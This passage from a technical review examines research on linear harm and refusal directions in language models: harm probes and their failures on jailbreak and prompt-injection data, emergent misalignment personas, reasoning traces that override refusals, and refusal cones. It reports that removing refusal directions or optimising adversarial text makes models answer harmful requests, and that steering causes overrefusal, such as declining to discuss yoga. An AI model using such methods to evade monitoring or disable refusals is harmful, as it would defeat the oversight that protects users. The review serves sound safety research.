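If probes learn whatever separates their training sets, one remedy is to remove differences unrelated to harm. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* describes six large datasets of matched pairs built for this purpose. In one pair, the harmful request contains "which printer turns out passable twenty pound notes at home", and the harmless one has "stage money" in place of "twenty pound". In the jailbreak and prompt-injection datasets, both requests in a pair have the same wrapper, so a probe cannot tell them apart by the wrapper alone.

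These datasets need far more examples than the usual ones. On several public safety datasets, a probe for a seven-billion-parameter model came close to its best AUROC with just 32 labelled examples. On the matched pairs, the probe's error, defined as 1 − AUROC, kept falling over thousands of examples or more. It roughly followed this formula:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N), where E(N) = A × N^(−α)

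N is the model's size in billions of parameters and D is the number of labels. With no labels the error is 0.5, the same as guessing. With unlimited labels it falls to E(N), which is lower for larger models. For telling true statements from false ones in the Qwen2.5 family, A is 0.15, α is 0.22 and B is 3,400. The formula gives a seven-billion-parameter model an AUROC of about 0.55 with 200 labels, 0.86 with 10,000 and 0.90 with a million. The constants differ for the harm datasets and for other kinds of probe, so these figures are not directly comparable with Llorente-Saguer's 0.98 from 200 examples. But they suggest that harm in public datasets is easy to detect partly because of the wording.

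The main results come from probes trained and tested on the same dataset. They show how much data a probe needs to detect harm when vocabulary is little help, but not whether training on matched pairs makes a probe work better on data from a new source.

In other studies that do test probes on new sources, more varied training data helps to some extent. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, collected 13 datasets of attacks, harmful requests and ordinary messages, and left each one out of training in turn. Probes trained without AdvBench had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on it in all three models, so the extreme failures that Wang and colleagues found on AdvBench are avoidable. On HarmBench, though, the AUROC was only 0.81 to 0.89. Llorente-Saguer got 0.96 with AdvBench as the only harmful training data, although he tested on half as many HarmBench requests and used different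 harmless texts.

The models again differ more on the stricter metric. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the same probes caught 78% of AdvBench in Llama, 61% in Qwen and 21% in Gemma, even though the AUROCs differed by less than 0.01.

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, had mixed results with a detector that follows the last token's score through all the layers. They trained it on the broad WildGuardMix collection and tested it unchanged on other datasets. They measured F1, which combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flags that are correct. The detector scored 91 to 96 out of 100 on XSTest, depending on the model, but 63 to 75 on ToxicChat, which contains messages from real users. Four separate safety classifiers scored between 53 and 79 on ToxicChat, so the difficulty is not specific to detectors that read activations.

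People also disguise harmful requests deliberately, which can defeat a probe that works well on plain ones.

### Asking the model to classify the request first

Wang and colleagues' models identified harmful requests when asked about them, so a probe might detect these requests better if the model is asked about the input before the probe reads the activation. This method is called prompted probing. David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message telling the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activation at the end of the instruction, and the system removes the instruction before the model answers the user.

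They compared this instruction with other added texts to find out which part of it matters. The table gives the average change from adding nothing, in percentage points, on datasets left out of training.

| Added text | Model | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Read the message carefully" | Llama | −0.4 | −9.1 |
| | Qwen | +0.8 | +4.7 |
| | Gemma | +0.6 | +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | Llama | +3.6 | −8.4 |
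| | Qwen | +1.2 | +4.2 |
| | Gemma | +2.7 | +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | Llama | +3.8 | +19.6 |
| | Qwen | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| | Gemma | +3.2 | +24.2 |

Asking the model to sort messages into meaningless classes A and B improved the AUROC about as much as naming the real classes, so the gain in ranking doesn't depend on words like "malicious" in the instruction. However, naming the real classes did matter at a low false-alarm rate in Llama and Gemma. The probe may be detecting the word "malicious" or "benign" that the model is about to produce at the start of its reply. If so, it detects the model's answer to the classification instruction, which is useful for monitoring, rather than a direction that is present whenever the model processes a harmful request.

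The Gemma results are the most direct evidence on whether there is one stable harm direction. David and Fomin computed a separate direction for each source of malicious messages. With nothing added to the messages, the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.18, and a direction fitted to all but one source separated the remaining source from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.74. Adding a request to classify raised the cosine similarity to 0.90 and the AUROC to about 0.93.

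The change may be partly due to the added text giving every message the same ending, which reduces the kind of last-token effect that Chang and colleagues found. The AUROC rose to about 0.93 with any added text, even an irrelevant remark about the ocean. Low similarity between directions from different datasets could therefore be due more to how the messages end than to how the model represents harm. In Llama and Qwen, the corresponding AUROCs were already 0.93 and 0.96 without added text, and adding it barely changed them.

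Prompted probing does not make these probes reliable on unfamiliar datasets. With the best instruction and a 1% false-alarm rate, they caught an average of 51% of malicious messages in Llama, 42% in Gemma and 35% in Qwen. On some datasets, the probes missed almost every malicious message. For example, on one collection of prompt injections, the Qwen probe caught 15% with no added instruction and 0.5% when the model was asked to classify the message.

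## Whether different kinds of harm have separate directions

A direction can pick out harmful requests in general without distinguishing fraud from malware. Shah and colleagues compared their probes for 55 topics and found that nearly all of the probes' weights lay along one shared direction. Later work with better-matched texts found that some kinds of harm also have a distinctive component beyond what they share, but researchers have rarely checked whether that component persists when the texts are reworded.

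### Fifty-five probes and one dominant direction

Shah and colleagues trained their probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the output of each layer's attention step, which copies information between tokens. They used singular value decomposition to find how many directions they needed to describe the 55 weight vectors.

This calculation finds the direction along which the vectors have the largest total squared length, then the perpendicular direction with the largest share of what is left, and so on. The square roots of those totals are the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The first m directions together hold this share of the total, known as the energy:

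(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²)

The effective rank is the smallest m that reaches a chosen share, such as 95%.

In the earlier toy example, the direction for fraud is (4, 3) and the direction for malware is (3, 4). Along (1, 1)/√2, both score 7/√2, so their squared scores add up to 49. Along (1, −1)/√2, they score 1/√2 and −1/√2, so their squared scores add up to 1. The first direction accounts for 49/50, or 98%, of the total, so the effective rank at 95% is 1, even though fraud and malware differ only along the second direction.

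In the real model, the effective rank at 95% was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. Qwen2-7B-Instruct showed a similar pattern at lower shares. The probes clearly have a lot in common, but this is weak evidence about whether the harms are separable, because the calculation doesn't subtract the average of the 55 vectors first, so whatever they all share dominates the first direction.

### What the shared baseline can explain

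Every topic's baseline was ten requests from Alpaca. As derived earlier, noise in a shared set of harmless texts gives unrelated categories a cosine of about 0.5 when the groups are the same size. If n vectors have equal length and every pair has a cosine of c, the first direction holds a share of (1 + (n − 1)c) / n. For 55 vectors with a cosine of 0.5, that is 51%. A share of 95% requires a cosine of about 0.95, so this kind of noise is probably not the main explanation. However, the 0.5 figure applies to differences in means and may not hold for trained probes.

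A difference between the two datasets could produce a cosine that high. The harmful requests all came from one collection and the harmless ones from another, so every probe could use the same differences in phrasing. If each vector had a shared part with a squared length of 19 and a part of its own with a squared length of 1, the cosines would be 0.95, whether the shared part represented harm or the style of the harmful dataset.

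Some of the probes seem to have learned much the same thing. Shah and colleagues listed the ten highest-scoring words for several probes on a separate collection of texts. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of the ten, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the". They also clustered the weight vectors, and the clusters matched the dataset's broader categories no better than chance. However, each topic had only ten requests, so the probes may have been too noisy to show any structure that exists in the model.

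### Why new probes still worked

Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe. Average accuracy fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, and AUROC from 0.97 to 0.96, which suggests that topics have more than one direction. Llorente-Saguer had found much larger drops after removing a difference-in-means direction.

Those drops were largely due to arithmetic that doesn't apply in the same way to a trained probe's weights. In the earlier example with stretched clouds, removing the logistic regression direction, (3, 0.25), leaves most of the gap in the second number, and a new probe can reach an AUROC of about 0.75.

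The data split may also have raised the new probes' accuracy. Each probe had 20 requests, and 10% of the data was used for testing. Holding out whole requests would have left two for testing, so accuracy could only have been 0, 50% or 100%. Every reported accuracy was above 83% and the averages were around 90%, so the split was probably over tokens. A probe could then score well on a test token by recognising a request it had seen in training.

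Shah and colleagues suggest that the high accuracy after removal may indicate a non-linear representation. But the new probes were also linear, so the simpler explanation is that more than one linear direction separates each topic from Alpaca.

The interventions revealed more about harm in general than about specific kinds of harm. Removing all 55 directions raised the share of safe replies to 100 harmful requests from 89% to 91%, and removing only the dominant direction did the same. A change of two replies is too small to show that the two removals are equivalent. Steering along the dominant direction cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak method from 94% to 50% in Llama, but the rate stayed at 100% in Qwen.

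Shah and colleagues tested the probes on harmful requests and maths problems from other datasets, where the probes averaged 65% accuracy. They didn't reword any requests, and no test required a probe to distinguish one kind of harm from another.

### Subtracting what all harms share

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, avoided the shared baseline by giving each kind of harm its own harmless texts. They wrote 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests for each of 11 categories. In one pair, the harmful request is for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis, and the harmless version replaces the cannabis with heirloom tomatoes. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one.

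For each category, they calculated the difference in means at the last token of the request. They did the same for a further 100 pairs drawn from all the categories, which gave a vector for general harm. The category residual is what remains of the category's vector v after ablating the general vector:

residual = v − (v · ĝ)ĝ

Here ĝ is the general vector scaled to length 1. Suppose the general vector is (3, 4), so ĝ is (0.6, 0.8), and the fraud vector is (5, 5). The fraud vector has a component of 7 along ĝ, so its general part is (4.2, 5.6), which leaves a residual of (0.8, −0.6). A malware vector of (3.4, 6.2) has the same component along ĝ, but its residual is (−0.8, 0.6). The two original vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but their residuals point in opposite directions.

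To test whether a residual itself represents harm, Park and colleagues described a harmless request to the model and asked whether the request could cause harm. They then added the residual to the activations at the request's tokens and counted how many answers changed from "No" to "Certainly". If the fraud residual only encoded the subject of money, adding it should make a request seem more financial but no more harmful.

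The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had small effects, and the remaining five, which include fraud and malware, had little or none. Fraud may therefore differ from other harms in these models mostly by topic.

The order of the 11 categories was similar across the models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. The order was less consistent for refusal, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80 when Park and colleagues added the residuals to ordinary requests and counted new refusals. With only 11 categories, 0.59 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In Qwen, the hate residual raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1% of requests. The illegal activity residual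 raised that share by 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1% of requests.

Some general harm may remain in the residuals, because the general vector is an estimate. If two independent estimates of it had a cosine of 0.9, each would be about 18 degrees from the true direction. Subtracting the projection onto one of them would leave a piece about 32% as long as the general part. Park and colleagues also scaled all residuals to the same length before steering, which enlarges that piece most in categories whose residuals were short. The remaining general harm could inflate some of the steering effects, but it doesn't easily explain why five of the 11 categories showed almost no effect, since the same error affects all of them.

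### How a perpendicular direction can still raise general harm

Each residual is constructed to be perpendicular to the general harm vector at its own layer. Park and colleagues added residuals at one layer and measured how closely the activations at later layers aligned with the general harm vectors there. Most residuals increased this alignment more than random perpendicular directions did, and the effect was usually largest when the residual was added in the middle or later layers.

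Adding a residual can raise general harm in a later layer, even if the residual is perpendicular to the general harm direction when it is added. Suppose the first number in an activation is its general harm score and the second is its score along the residual. Adding the residual to (0, 0) gives (0, 1), which leaves general harm at 0. If a later layer adds half of the second number to the first, the activation becomes (0.5, 1), and general harm rises to 0.5. Removing the general direction at one early layer would not prevent this.

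In the main results, the added vector was large, at 60% of the activation's length, and smaller additions had weaker effects. The experiment therefore shows that later layers can turn a residual into general harm, but not how much they do so when the model processes an ordinary harmful request.

Park and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their tests on a second set of 100 harmless requests. But they did not reword the harmful and harmless pairs used to build the residuals, so the residual for hate might partly reflect how people usually phrase hateful requests, and that phrasing could be similar for all three models.

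### From topics to what the model does

*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how models come to help with harmful requests, which the topic of a request doesn't show. It covers 1,018 reasoning traces that four open models wrote before answering such requests. Each of the 56,931 sentences in these traces has one of 16 labels for what it does. "Refusal suppression", for example, means that the model recognises a reason to refuse and overrides it, while "obfuscation" means advice on avoiding detection. People labelled 691 sentences with fairly good agreement, and a language model labelled the full set.

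Kakkar and colleagues highlighted four pairs of behaviours that sound alike or often occur together. One pair was refusal suppression and risk acknowledgement, in which the model notes a danger without deciding what to do. The directions for these two were nearly perpendicular, and so were those for each of the other pairs, at least in the later layers. Kakkar and colleagues concluded from this that the behaviours occupy distinct directions.

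Sorting sentences into the 16 behaviours was much harder. The table gives the macro F1, which is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. The three methods are difference in means, linear probes and recursive feature machines. Recursive feature machines find the directions that matter most to a non-linear classifier.

| Method | Harmful or safe | All 16 behaviours |
| --- | --- | --- |
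| Difference in means | 0.70–0.80 | 0.30–0.42 |
| Recursive feature machine | 0.70–0.80 | 0.25–0.38 |
| Linear probe | Above 0.85 | 0.46–0.50 |

The methods beat the macro F1 of 0.035 that always guessing the most common behaviour would give on the 16-way task, so they did learn something. But RoBERTa, a small text classifier, scored 0.50 without access to the activations, so the probes showed no clear advantage over classifying the text directly.

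### How perpendicular directions can classify badly

Part of the problem may be the rule for choosing a label. The classifier scored each sentence along all 16 directions and chose the highest score, with no separate cut-off for each direction. Suppose risk acknowledgement sentences average 5 along their own direction and 9 along the refusal suppression direction, while refusal suppression sentences average 3 and 10 along the same two directions. The directions are perpendicular and both scores differ between the behaviours, but the classifier would label the average sentence of either kind as refusal suppression. Subtracting 4 from the first score and 9.5 from the second would give both average sentences the correct label.

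The true label was often near the top even when it wasn't first. Linear probes ranked it in their top five about 97% of the time.

Rare behaviours also lower macro F1. Refusal suppression makes up 0.5% of the sentences, while giving harmful technical knowledge makes up 39%. In 10,000 sentences, a detector that catches 90% of refusal suppression and wrongly flags 2% of everything else would find 47 of the 52 real cases but also raise 199 false alarms. Its F1 would be only 0.31, even though its AUROC would be at least 0.88 and probably much higher.

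A more basic problem is that some labels depend on what the model writes next. A sentence warning that an activity is illegal counts as risk acknowledgement if the model then refuses, but as "performative safety" if it goes on to help. The annotators saw the whole trace, but the activations for a sentence depend only on that sentence and the text before it. A probe can therefore tell the two labels apart only if the text so far already indicates whether the model will refuse or help.

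The low cosines are also less informative than they look, because Kakkar and colleagues compared each behaviour with all the others, and such a comparison tends to produce low cosines. With differences in means and 16 equally common behaviours, the vectors would add up to zero. If they were also equally long, their average cosine would be −1/15, or about −0.07, regardless of the sentences' content. The behaviours in the dataset are far from equally common, so this is only a rough guide.

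Kakkar and colleagues kept each trace entirely in either the training set or the test set, but they did not reword any sentences. A probe for refusal suppression could have learned to detect words such as "but" and "however", which often mark the point where the model overrides its own objection.

### Misaligned personas

In 2025, researchers found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the training strengthens a persona, a general pattern of character that the model already represents. If so, bad conduct in code, medicine and finance should share a direction or a small subspace.

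Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for a persona subspace in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any training that induces emergent misalignment. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious, so any difference in the answer's activations had to come from the instruction. From these differences, Nadaf calculated a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains.

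The average squared cosine between the subspaces was 0.51, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. For random subspaces it would be 0.0008. Subspaces for writing style overlapped more, at 0.80, so a large overlap between domains is not specific to harm. But the shared persona subspace had an overlap of only 0.18 with the shared style subspace, which suggests that the persona subspace mostly captures something other than style.

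Interventions gave stronger evidence. Removing the persona subspace throughout training on bad examples reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But removing it during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the subspace may be needed to imitate any reckless speaker. Removing it after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so the trained model may have other ways to produce the behaviour.

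Nadaf also compared three models that others had trained, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports advice. Their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes. These three domains may be unusually alike. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained six copies of a larger Qwen model, one on each of the same three kinds of advice and one each on insecure code, legal advice and security advice. When the models had to choose whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI fit them better, the medical, financial and sports models chose the misaligned one in at least 96% of trials. The other three always chose the aligned one, although they also gave many harmful answers.

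The directions for harmful answers divided less neatly. Their cosines were 0.65 to 0.81 among the first three models, but the medical model's direction was also close to those of the legal and security models, at 0.70 to 0.72. Within each model, the direction for harmful answers was nearly perpendicular to the direction for describing itself as misaligned. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that the model encodes the two independently. But they averaged activations over the model's own replies, which in the self-description tests were often just a label or a number, so the self-description direction may partly reflect which answer the model wrote.

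A shared subspace can also contain several features. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, to compare four models before and after this kind of training. The training strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with a single feature could produce misalignment rates of up to 62%.

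None of these three studies tested whether a persona direction stays stable when the wording changes. Nadaf pooled 12 variants of the instructions but compared domains, not wordings. Vetter and colleagues did find that the form of the training data affects whether broad misalignment appears. Training on human-written documents did not reliably cause it, but training on questions and answers derived from the same content did.

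### Persona directions across formats and during training

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the effect of rewording. They extracted directions for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour from OLMo-3-7B at 17 points in its pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For evil, they built directions from three formats, which were a description of a character called Alex, a dialogue and a narrated story. They then steered the model with each direction in each format. The table gives the average rise in a judge's evil score, which runs from 0 to 100.

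| Source of the direction | Tested on description | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogue | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Narration | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

Every direction worked in every format, although one result, 3.7, was not statistically significant. The results depended more on the test format than on where the direction came from, and the direction from narration did better on dialogue than the direction from dialogue did. Scores varied so much between answers that the differences between directions may be noise.

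The earliest directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet they could still steer the finished model. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that the three formats share one direction. The format test also covered only evil, so it doesn't show whether the directions for evil stay separable from those for other traits. Evil and impoliteness may be hard to separate, because their directions changed in parallel during training.

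The direction for each trait became extractable at a different point in training. The evil direction reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens of text, whereas the humour direction had barely appeared by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, weakened the effect of the impolite direction but not of the others. The evil and sycophantic directions weakened only in the next stage, when the model learned from preferences between answers.

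### Seven categories under new vocabulary

In an exploratory report, Maruyama and Pace ran the most direct test of how harm categories hold up under rewording. They followed seven categories through 39 stages of OLMo 3 7B's training. At each stage, they computed a direction for each category as the difference in means between 1,000 requests from that category and a shared set of Alpaca requests. They then tested these directions on new requests, both as written and after a language model had rewritten them with different vocabulary. They rewrote the harmless requests too.

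On the original wording, the directions had AUROCs of about 0.9 or more even at the start of training. The model had random weights then and had learned nothing about harm, so the directions must have relied on surface features such as the words themselves. On the reworded requests, the early AUROCs were only about 0.6–0.8. They rose during pretraining, sooner for violence and privacy than for some other categories, and were high in the fully trained model.

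This is good evidence that the final directions depend on more than vocabulary, but the rewriting did not remove every surface cue, since the early AUROCs were not close to 0.5. The rewriter also had instructions to match the original length and punctuation for harmful requests but not for harmless ones, which could have introduced a new difference between them.

Mohammad and Bayazıt also report stability across paraphrases and kinds of harm, but they studied a general harm direction, fitted separately at each layer. In Llama, the scores of harmful requests stayed near zero for roughly the first eight layers and then rose steadily. The pattern was similar in three other model families. These results support a stable component shared across kinds of harm, rather than a separate direction for each kind.

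In Maruyama and Pace's comparison, the seven categories never merged into one direction. Violence, financial crime, non-violent crime and drug-related requests stayed close together, while privacy remained furthest from the rest. Much of this arrangement was already present in the untrained model, so differences in vocabulary could explain part of it. Privacy and hate speech moved closer to general harm during supervised fine-tuning.

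The rewording test measured only how well each direction separated its own category from harmless requests. A direction for financial crime would have passed even if it responded equally to violence. To test separability, Maruyama and Pace could set a suitable cut-off for each direction, score the reworded requests from all seven categories along every direction, and check whether each category still scores highest on its own direction.

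## Recognising harm, refusing and complying

A model can comply with a request that scores high on a harmfulness direction and refuse one that scores low. Suppose a probe flags all of 1,000 harmful requests and none of 1,000 harmless ones, and the model answers 50 of the harmful requests. The probe detects harmful requests perfectly, but as predictions that the model will comply, its flags are right only 5% of the time. Predicting compliance requires a signal of what the model is about to do, which research on refusal directions originally set out to find.

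### What "mediated by a single direction" meant

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Removing that direction at every layer and token made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless requests. One model, for example, declined to explain the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

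"Mediated by a single direction" meant that the direction was necessary for the models to refuse and that adding it was enough to cause a refusal. Other directions might pass the same tests. Arditi and colleagues described their work as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how to extract the direction.

Arditi and colleagues also left open what their direction represents, acknowledging that it could stand for "harm" or "danger". Chat models refuse nearly all the harmful requests in such datasets and answer nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference in means reflects both harm and refusal. The yoga reply fits either interpretation, because a model that treated yoga as dangerous would also refuse to discuss it.

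### Harm at one token and refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by including requests that the models handled wrongly. They checked whether these requests more closely resembled refused harmful requests or answered harmless ones, both at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template.

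| Mishandled request | Closer group at the end of the instruction | Closer group at the end of the template |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by harmfulness, and at the end of the template they grouped by whether the model refused or complied. Shared phrasing could explain part of the grouping by harmfulness, since harmful requests from the same collection tend to be worded alike whether or not the model refuses them. Alarming vocabulary is a poor explanation, because harmless requests with alarming words, which models often refuse because of those words, still grouped with the other harmless requests.

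Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. That alone is weak evidence that they are distinct, because Llorente-Saguer's directions for harm were also far apart when he pooled tokens differently. Adding either direction to harmless requests made the models refuse, so counting refusals could not distinguish them either.

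They therefore designed the reply inversion task, in which recognising more harm and refusing more should lead to opposite answers. The prompt describes what a user wants and asks whether it could cause harm. The model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The table gives their two examples.

| What the user wants | Normal answer | After changing harmfulness | After adding refusal |
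| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it to the cake question should have produced "Certainly". Instead, the answer generally stayed "No", and in the bomb example it changed from "Certainly" to "No". This is good evidence that the two directions do different things. Park and colleagues later used the same kind of question to test their category residuals.

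The test shows less clearly what the refusal direction does. A model that answers "No" here is answering the question, incorrectly in the bomb example, rather than declining to answer. The direction might represent a decision to decline, which the model expresses as "No" when the prompt allows only two answers, or it might just make words that often begin a refusal more likely. Repeating the test without prescribing the two answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

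Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. A model could therefore represent fraud and violence differently but refuse both in much the same way. If so, a stable refusal direction would be weak evidence that the directions for fraud and violence are also stable.

The strongest evidence against using a model's harmfulness signal to predict whether it will comply comes from models trained further to accept harmful instructions. Zhao and colleagues found that this training barely changed the signal, so nearly the same score preceded a refusal in one version of a model and an answer in another.

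A high harmfulness score at the end of the instruction followed by a low refusal score at the end of the template would be a better warning of compliance. Researchers would still have to label the reply itself, because the scores would not measure its content.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline requests that have nothing to do with harm, such as a request to translate a recording they cannot hear. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four concern requests that treat the model as human, need abilities it lacks, leave out necessary information or have no definite answer. The eleventh comes from XSTest. Each direction is the difference in means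 between 32 requests that call for a refusal and 32 ordinary ones.

The cosines between these directions in Gemma were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but they covered a wide range.

| Pair of refusals | Cosine |
| --- | --- |
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| No definite answer and missing abilities | 0.80 |
| Hate speech and professional advice | 0.75 |
| Hate speech and missing information | 0.42 |
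| Help with crimes and treating the model as human | 0.41 |
| General safety (WildGuardMix) and missing information | 0.13 |
| XSTest and missing information | −0.06 |

Most of the low cosines are between safety refusals and other refusals. The four kinds of safety refusal from the SorryBench dataset had cosines of 0.73 to 0.92 with each other, so the result is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal is fairly consistent across risks.

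Sampling noise explains little of the variation. When Joad and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 32 requests from the same category, the resulting directions had average cosine similarities of 0.96 to 0.99. Some of these sets overlapped, since SorryBench has only 50 hate speech requests, so any two sets of 32 share at least 14. But the average was also 0.98 for WildGuardMix, which has 485 requests that call for a refusal.

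The directions also reflect more than which dataset the requests came from. The direction for safety refusals from the CoCoNot dataset had cosines of 0.81 to 0.89 with the SorryBench directions, but only 0.55 to 0.72 with the directions for the other four kinds of refusal from CoCoNot. However, ten of the 11 categories shared one pool of ordinary requests, which makes their directions look more alike, so the true differences may be larger.

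Topic is harder to rule out. Joad and colleagues had a language model label the subject of every request without showing it the refusal categories, then merged the labels into 18 subject areas. Every category covered many areas, and the most common area, violence and weapons, made up only 12% of all requests, so the categories don't each have their own subject. But the proportions of subjects differed between categories, and a difference in means depends on those proportions, so matching them would be a stronger control.

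### Similar effects when added, different effects when removed

Despite the low cosines, steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Joad and colleagues used 100 requests that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model refused 50% of each group. At the strength used for their main results, every direction made Gemma refuse 92–100% of the requests it should refuse and 93–100% of those it should answer. They describe the directions as one shared control for refusal.

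When a model refuses almost everything, though, differences between the directions are hidden. At 30% of that strength, all 11 directions led Gemma to refuse 91–99% of the requests it should refuse, but they differed in how many harmless requests it refused. Gemma refused 38% of harmless requests with the direction for missing information and 82% with the direction for professional advice, compared with 50% without steering. The directions are therefore less interchangeable than the main results suggest.

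Scoring each reply as a refusal or an answer also hides differences in what the model writes. Along the direction for requests that treat the model as human, all of Gemma's refusals cited its nature or abilities. Along the direction for missing information, 76% of its refusals treated the request as unclear. This pattern was weaker in the other models. In Llama, the most common reason along the "human" direction was safety, given in only 48% of refusals.

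Removing a direction gave more varied results. In one test, Joad and colleagues derived a single direction from safety requests, removed it from Gemma, and gave the model requests it had previously refused. Gemma then refused at most 15% of the requests in each of the seven safety-related sets, but 34–45% in each of the other four. The safety direction therefore contributes to the refusals in those four sets but doesn't account for all of them.

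The directions for individual categories are harder to interpret. Removing a direction fitted to one set of WildGuardMix requests stopped only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals across all categories. Removing a direction fitted to 32 other refusals, chosen using the dataset's refusal labels, stopped 76%. The choice of requests within a dataset can therefore matter more than their category. The first direction stopped only 2.5% of refusals even in the safety-related sets, so its failure on other categories is not evidence that those categories have separate mechanisms.

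Mixing categories helped, but not reliably. Directions fitted to requests from all 11 categories stopped 35–46% of refusals on average, depending on the model. In Qwen, the figure ranged from 17% to 64% depending on which requests Joad and colleagues sampled. The paper's summary table gives 70–87% for a mixed direction, but those numbers match the detailed results for other ways of choosing requests.

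Steering along different refusal directions has similar effects, which Joad and colleagues attribute to a shared core of features. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 1,000 features most associated with each kind of refusal in Gemma. At a given layer, any two kinds shared 73–98% of these features. Some of this overlap may come from the shared pool of ordinary requests, because features that are rare in that pool will rank highly for every kind of refusal.

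### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for directions by their effects on replies instead of computing them from averages. Adding a direction had to cause refusals, and removing it had to prevent them while leaving answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged. Removing the directions they found lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, about 40% less than removing differences in means did. Some of the side effects of removing Arditi and colleagues' direction, which is a difference in means, therefore probably came from things other than refusal that were mixed into the average.

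They then looked for whole regions in which every direction passes these tests. A refusal cone consists of all directions of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0

where the b's are perpendicular directions of length 1 and at least one λ is above 0. If b₁ is (1, 0) and b₂ is (0, 1), the cone is a quarter of the plane. It includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), because subtracting one refusal direction might cancel the effect of the other.

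Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by sampling 256 random directions from it and removing them one at a time. They found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions had weak effects, especially in small models. In Gemma-2-2B, performance dropped significantly beyond four dimensions.

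These cones show that refusal does not have a unique direction. This is consistent with the finding that removing one particular direction stops most refusals. The models may not normally use every direction in a cone, however. A search for large effects can find pathways that ordinary requests never activate, a problem Makelov and colleagues described.

Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by adding text to harmful requests, optimised to lower the score along one of their directions. The score fell and the model answered 36% of the requests, so text can affect refusal through this direction. But an ordinary paraphrase, which isn't optimised to lower the score, may not have this effect.

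### Why perpendicular directions can depend on each other

Perpendicular refusal directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms, because later layers can link them, as they did with the category residuals. Each direction can also affect the other. Suppose an activation is (2, 1), and the next layer adds 1 to both numbers if their sum is at least 2.5, producing (3, 2). If a researcher sets the second number to 0 before this layer, the sum is only 2 and the layer adds nothing, so the first number ends at 2 instead of 3. Setting only the first number to 0 likewise leaves the second at 1 instead of 2.

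Wollschläger and colleagues found such a mutual effect in real models. They identified a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. Removing either direction made the activations in later layers align less with the other.

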